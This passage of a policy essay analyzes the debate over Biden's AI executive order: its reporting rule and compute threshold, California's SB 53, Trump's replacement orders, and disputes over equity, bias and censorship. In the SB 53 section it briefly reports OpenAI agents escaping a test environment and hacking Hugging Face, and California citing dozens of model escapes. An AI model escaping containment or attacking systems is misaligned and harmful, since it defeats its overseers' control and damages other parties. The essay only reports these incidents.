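Mace also cited a warning from John Villasenor, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, that foreign intelligence services would know where to look for the industry's secrets if the government gathered reports from every leading AI company. The reports would include the locations of large clusters, the measures protecting model weights, and the dangerous abilities that red-teaming had found.

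Commerce answered mainly with a legal protection, promising to treat the information as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which prohibits publishing it unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defense. That would prevent competitors from getting the reports by requesting them, but it would not protect the reports from hackers. The department had reason to worry about hacking, because Chinese intruders had broken into Raimondo's email account in 2023. Eleven months after Biden signed the order, the department's proposal called the information "extremely sensitive" and still asked for suggestions on how to collect and store it.

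Villasenor's argument is one of the better ones against the rule because it does not depend on the reports being expensive. But a theft of the reports would probably have done limited damage. The order did not require companies to hand over model weights, so the thief would have learned how companies protected their models without obtaining one. Large data centers are hard to hide in any case. Commerce could have kept the rule and reduced the risk by asking for less detail about security or by inspecting the most sensitive documents at the companies' offices.

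### Whether computing power measures danger

Besides objecting to the burden of reporting, critics argued that the threshold would single out the wrong models. If so, even a report that was easy to prepare would be wasted effort.

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made this case in a 2024 paper on the limits of compute thresholds. Hooker argued that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, better algorithms and extra training after the main run can make a small model outperform an older, larger one, and some techniques improve a model's answers by using more computing power after training. A fixed threshold therefore goes out of date. Hooker also pointed out that hardly any existing model would have crossed the 10^26 threshold, so governments were basing it on a guess about future models.

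Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in another paper that year, but only as a first filter to find the models that deserve closer examination. They agreed that computing power is an imperfect measure of danger and thought it should not be used to decide what precautions a developer must take. Its advantage is that a company can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model, and that outsiders can check it.

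Biden's rule roughly followed their recommendation. The threshold determined who had to report, and the red-teaming results were supposed to show whether a model was dangerous. Such a filter can still work if some harmless models exceed the threshold, because their developers only have to file a report, but it fails if dangerous models fall below it, because the government will not hear about them.

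By 2026 that had become a serious problem. In December *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), presented data on how the company's models had improved. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set performance records, took less computing to train than the order's threshold of 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms and considered the amount of computing an insufficient guide to a model's abilities.

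Anthropic's figure falls short even though it includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reported the inclusion from a clarification on social media. Commerce's proposed definition of training would also have included that stage. Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, so a count that left it out could miss gains. Radar Digital gives the example of three Claude Sonnet models that were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities.

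The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same discussion on the forum LessWrong, thought that Anthropic's largest models had probably passed 10^26 operations. If so, Anthropic would still have had to notify Commerce, which could then have asked about the company's smaller models. But a developer that built a dangerous model entirely below the threshold, on a cluster too small to report, would have escaped notice.

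Anthropic's figures make the rule look less burdensome, since one of the world's leading developers could have released most of its models without crossing the reporting threshold. They also support Hooker's prediction that a fixed threshold would become outdated. Biden had told Commerce to update the thresholds regularly, which was the right remedy in principle, but lowering them to account for better algorithms would have extended the rule to the smaller companies that the high threshold exempted.

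### California's threshold and Trump's alternative

After Trump had abandoned the threshold, California adopted it in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025 and defines a frontier model as one that takes more than 10^26 operations to train. The act's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which protects startups directly, as Biden's rule did not. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a system in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency and incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

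AI advanced rapidly in the year after California passed its law, so it is hard to argue that reporting duties at this threshold stop development. They could still have slowed it slightly, since nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without them.

SB 53 was less successful at catching dangerous events. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This was probably because of how the law defines a reportable incident, not because of its 10^26 computing threshold. Most of the incidents companies must report involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and a hack can be serious without causing any of them.

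In November 2026 California went further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for compulsory safety standards, independent testing during training, and powers to shut down dangerous models and to limit AI that designs its own successors. Anyone who feared in 2023 that reporting would lead to stricter control can cite California as an example. However, the reason the governor's office gave for the stricter rules was dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their test environments.

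Trump chose a test of models' abilities instead of a computing threshold. On 2 June 2026 he signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order that begins by crediting his administration with removing the constraints Biden had placed on AI developers. It directs officials to build a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattacks and related tasks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this section to require a license or permit.

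This is more intrusive than Biden's rule in one respect for developers that take part, because officials get the model itself and not just documents about it. But developers can refuse, which Biden's rule did not allow. Trump's test also avoids Hooker's objection, since a small model with dangerous cyber abilities can qualify. It cannot serve the purpose that Heim and Koessler had in mind for a computing threshold, because officials can test only a model that already exists and that its developer has agreed to share. Under Commerce's proposal, officials would have learned of a large training run up to six months before it began.

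## Whether the order imposed left-wing ideas on AI

The Republican platform's complaint about "Radical Leftwing ideas" conflated three problems. Software can make biased decisions about who gets a job, an apartment or a government benefit. A chatbot can give politically slanted answers. And officials can press a company to change what its chatbot says. Biden's order dealt at length with biased decisions and only briefly with what chatbots say. It gave officials no power over a private model's answers, but critics thought its reporting rule would help officials pressure companies.

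### What the order said about equity

Biden wrote in the Federal Register text that AI policy must be consistent with his administration's "dedication to advancing equity and civil rights". He would not tolerate AI that disadvantaged "those who are already too often denied equal opportunity and justice". Agencies were to follow this principle as far as existing law allowed, but it did not bind companies.

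Section 7 gave federal agencies tasks based on the principle. The attorney general had to coordinate enforcement of existing civil rights laws and report within a year on AI in sentencing, parole and policing. The Agriculture Department had to advise the states and localities that run its benefit programs on letting people appeal to a human and on checking whether their software achieved "equitable outcomes". The Labor Department had to publish guidance for federal contractors on hiring software, and the housing department had to publish guidance on tenant screening. Biden only encouraged two financial regulators to consider making lenders check their models for "bias or disparities affecting protected groups".

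The firmest equity provisions applied to the government. The White House budget office had to set minimum practices for agencies' use of AI that affected people's rights or safety, including, where appropriate, "assessing and mitigating disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination". It also had to advise agencies on safeguards against "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs" from generative AI. This advice was the closest the order came to setting a standard for what chatbots should say, and it covered only the chatbots that agencies used.

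The health department's final rule on discrimination did bind hospitals and insurers that take federal money. But the department had proposed it under the Affordable Care Act in 2022, more than a year before Biden signed the order.

### Equal treatment and equal results

Much of the disagreement was about the word "equity". In an earlier order on racial equity, which the AI order cites, Biden defined it as fair, just and impartial treatment of all individuals. Few Republicans would object to that definition, but many conservatives take the word to mean equal results for different groups. Phrases such as "equitable outcomes" and "disparate impacts" gave them some reason to read it that way.

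American law recognizes both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. Intentional discrimination means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral rule falls much harder on one group, even though nobody designed it to exclude anyone. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an employer could not require diplomas and aptitude tests that screened out Black workers and had no proven connection to the job.

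Suppose a résumé-screening program passes 60 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women. The women's rate is two thirds of the men's, below the four-fifths threshold that federal agencies have long used as a rough warning sign of discrimination. The employer can defend the program by showing that it measures something the job requires, but can still lose if it refuses to use an equally good method with less unequal results.

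Conservatives object that employers will avoid this trouble by adjusting results so that the numbers match across groups, which means treating individuals differently by race or sex. The Supreme Court took that danger seriously in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), when it ruled against New Haven for discarding a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored well. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. That December he made the same argument about AI in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), warning that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results.

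Biden's order did promote a contested idea of fairness, to the extent that it told agencies to look for unequal effects and reduce them. Calling that idea "radical" is harder to defend, because a Republican appointee, Chief Justice Warren Burger, wrote the *Griggs* opinion, and a Republican president, George H. W. Bush, signed the 1991 law that wrote disparate impact into the employment statute.

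### The route from testing to censorship

In their letter to the Commerce Department, the 20 attorneys general warned of officials "censoring responses in the name of combatting 'disinformation'", Fox News reported. They argued that the reporting rule was a pretext that would let the government find out who was building models and "exert pressure to bend those AI models to the administration's liking".

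Republicans could support their fear with the order's own text. The order made equity a goal of AI policy, defined red-teaming to include looking for discriminatory outputs, and required the largest developers to report red-team results. Republicans could argue that this let officials learn what a model said about race, sex or politics and pressure the company to change it.

The first two steps of the argument are sound, although the equity goal was binding only on agencies. The order's definition of red-teaming gives "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as its first example of a flaw. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy compared this definition with traditional ones and called it "clearly not limited to security".

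The third step is weaker, because companies did not have to report everything that fits the definition. Until NIST wrote its testing guidance, the order's list of reportable tests covered dangers such as biological weapons, and the only item that might touch on speech was "the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events". That phrase probably meant models that operate other software or machines, though it is vague enough to worry someone who fears a campaign against disinformation. In July 2023 Google, OpenAI and other developers had promised the White House that they would test for a very similar list of dangers, which included tool use and the control of physical systems. Their list also included bias and discrimination, which Biden's list of reportable tests left out.

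Once NIST's guidance was ready, companies would have to report "relevant" tests based on it, so NIST could in principle have added political bias to the guidance. But the first draft, released in July 2024, covered risks to security, the economy, and public health or safety. The second, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), "focuses on misuse risk" and has appendices on chemical, biological and cyber dangers. NIST did discuss harmful bias and false information in a separate guide to generative AI, which was voluntary and which the reporting rule did not mention.

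Critics could find better support in the Commerce Department's proposed regulation. In *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the department wrote that it needed to know how companies were "training those models to respond to different kinds of inputs". Out of context, that could cover how a chatbot answers a question about abortion. The department said it needed this information because military equipment must not behave unpredictably, but a later official could have used the same words for another purpose.

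The last step, pressure, requires no legal power. Adam Thierer told the March 2024 hearing that he feared "jawboning", or informal pressure by officials on private companies. Republicans believed that the Biden administration had already done this to social media companies over posts about COVID-19. The Supreme Court did not settle whether it had, because the majority in *Murthy v. Missouri* (June 2024) held that the plaintiffs had not shown they were entitled to sue. A month earlier, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, the Court had unanimously confirmed that officials may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech for them.

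The reporting rule would have given officials more information about the largest models, but they could complain about a publicly available chatbot without those reports. The attorneys general had identified a way the rule might be abused, but had not shown that the order required the abuse or that anyone had committed it.

### Cruz and the House Republicans

Ted Cruz pressed the charge hardest in the Senate. At a Commerce Committee session on 31 July 2024, he mocked the idea of a new bureaucracy to stop AI from "spreading disinformation, promoting bias, accelerating climate change", according to remarks the committee published. He also offered an amendment to an AI bill. The amendment would have required the president to forbid agency policies that call for designing AI to prevent unequal effects on protected groups. It targeted this idea of disparate impact, which was in the order, but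 would have done little about censorship, the danger Cruz emphasized that autumn. The bill never became law.

On 13 September, Cruz wrote to Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research organization that had helped the White House draft the order. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released, Cruz described the order as a plan to determine "what content Americans can see and share". He wrote that companies would have to report how well their models met NIST's "woke AI 'safety' standards". The order did require companies to report certain test results, but it set no score that a model had to reach.

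Cruz's evidence for a plot was mostly RAND's connections. Politico had reported that RAND staff gave the White House substantial drafts, particularly for section 4, and RAND had also researched misinformation for the Department of Homeland Security. But Cruz traced the order's contents to a RAND official's testimony at a Senate hearing on threats to national security, which suggests that security was RAND's main interest in section 4. He also cited an April 2024 RAND paper that suggested requirements for "basic content moderation regimes", which suggests that the order had not already created them.

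The House Judiciary Committee's Republicans published the longest version of the charge, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, on 18 December 2024. Trump had already won the election, so the report could not have influenced the platform or the vote. The Republicans accused the administration of pressing companies to build equity into their models, paying for automated tools to censor speech, and working with foreign regulators. Grants do give the government influence, and they don't depend on the reporting rule. But convincing proof of censorship would be a message from an official asking a developer to change a model's answer. In March 2025 the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, was still asking 16 technology companies for their communications with Biden's officials about AI.

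Cruz continued the campaign after Trump revoked the order. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, he questioned the Future of Privacy Forum about federal grants to "support the equitable use of AI". He said a proposed Texas law on algorithmic discrimination matched "Biden-era censorship around race and gender". A rule about who gets a loan is not censorship in any ordinary sense, and critics weakened a reasonable worry about speech by extending it to such rules.

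### The civil rights defense

Democrats mostly defended the order as a response to biased decisions. At the March hearing, Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, said algorithms trained on unrepresentative data "magnify human biases", according to the House Oversight Committee's transcript. She also accused Trump's first administration of using AI to identify lawful protesters. If true, that would make the government's own use of AI a threat to free speech.

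Nicol Turner Lee said she had seen people's opportunities "foreclosed simply because an algorithm made a decision". She told Pressley that people often cannot find out what goes into decisions about credit, housing or criminal justice. She praised Biden for using words like "equity" openly.

Turner Lee was less careful about speech. Nancy Mace asked whether developers should have to give the government all their test results, "even those concerning politics or religion". The three Republican witnesses objected, but Turner Lee said yes, "especially in high stakes". The order did not require this, so its most prominent defender at the hearing had endorsed something closer to what critics feared than to Biden's text.

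Mace had a better argument on discrimination, which was that AI was already subject to "a plethora of laws", including laws against discrimination. Federal enforcement agencies had said the same in a joint statement in April 2023. If she was right, much of section 7 only instructed agencies to enforce laws that Congress had already passed, which makes it harder to call radical. The section may also have been less necessary than Democrats claimed. Turner Lee's point about secrecy is the best reply, since rejected applicants cannot easily sue over a program they don't know about.

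### Gemini and the hiring program

Republicans' most memorable example came from Google's chatbot Gemini in February 2024. Users who asked for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 got Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, and requests for America's founders produced similar mistakes. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for requests where a range made no sense.

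There is no sign that Biden's order contributed to this. It did not tell companies to make images diverse. The Commerce Department had sent out its survey only days before Google released the feature, and NIST did not publish its first draft on testing until five months later. OpenAI had announced a similar technique for its own image generator in July 2022, before the order existed. The administration had encouraged companies to test for bias, and Google had promised to do so, so official opinion may have had some influence. But Google also had commercial reasons not to show only white people when a user asked for a doctor, and it was responsible for the clumsy execution.

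Amazon trained an experimental hiring program on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and it learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Jeffrey Dastin reported this for Reuters in 2018, after Amazon had abandoned the project. Nobody appears to have programmed it to prefer men, so a ban on intentional discrimination alone might miss bias that a test for unequal effects would catch.

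Google's correction for bias made Gemini's pictures false. Removing the penalty for "women's" would have made Amazon's program more accurate, because membership of a women's chess club is not evidence that someone is a bad engineer. Trump's warning about false results applies to Gemini but not to Amazon's program.

Existing law could apply to hiring software without the order. In August 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal claim that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. In July 2024 a federal judge let Derek Mobley, a Black job applicant over 40, pursue a claim that Workday's screening software had unequal effects, but dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination. Mobley's case could continue only because the law covers unequal effects, known as disparate impact. The order made a modest addition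 when the Labor Department published guidance in April 2024 reminding federal contractors that they remained responsible for the hiring software they used.

### Trump's order on "woke" AI

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not tune a model to favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). A vendor that breaks the terms can lose its contract and be charged for removing its product. Trump cited the Gemini pictures as a reason.

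Republicans had promised AI development "rooted in Free Speech". The argument that Trump's order keeps this promise is that it sets terms for government purchases without regulating the private market. Like any customer, an agency may choose a product that suits its work, and it has good reason to want accurate answers. Companies can still sell models with any politics to everyone else. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". He also let vendors comply by disclosing their instructions to the model, without handing over its weights. Supreme Court decisions broadly support the distinction between buying and regulating. The government can decide what it pays for, but it cannot use the money to control what a recipient says outside the program.

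One objection is that training a separate model for the government is expensive, so a vendor may adjust the version that everyone uses. This concern is limited because a vendor can cheaply give federal users different instructions without retraining the model. A more serious problem is that officials have to decide what counts as neutral. The order's description of DEI lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it objects to, but has no matching list of right-wing ideas. A developer that wanted to keep its contracts would therefore know which answers were likely to put them at risk.

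The argument that Trump may set standards for the chatbots the government buys also applies to Biden. Biden's advice on discriminatory and misleading outputs concerned agencies' own use of AI, and he told the budget office to bring AI contracts into line with its guidance.

Trump's order probably satisfies the narrow free-speech principle that the government must not punish or forbid private speech. It does not satisfy the broader principle behind the attorneys general's objection in 2024 that officials might use their knowledge of AI models to shape them to an administration's liking. Trump's order makes a model's political slant a condition of selling it to the government, whereas Biden's reporting rule might have made such influence easier.
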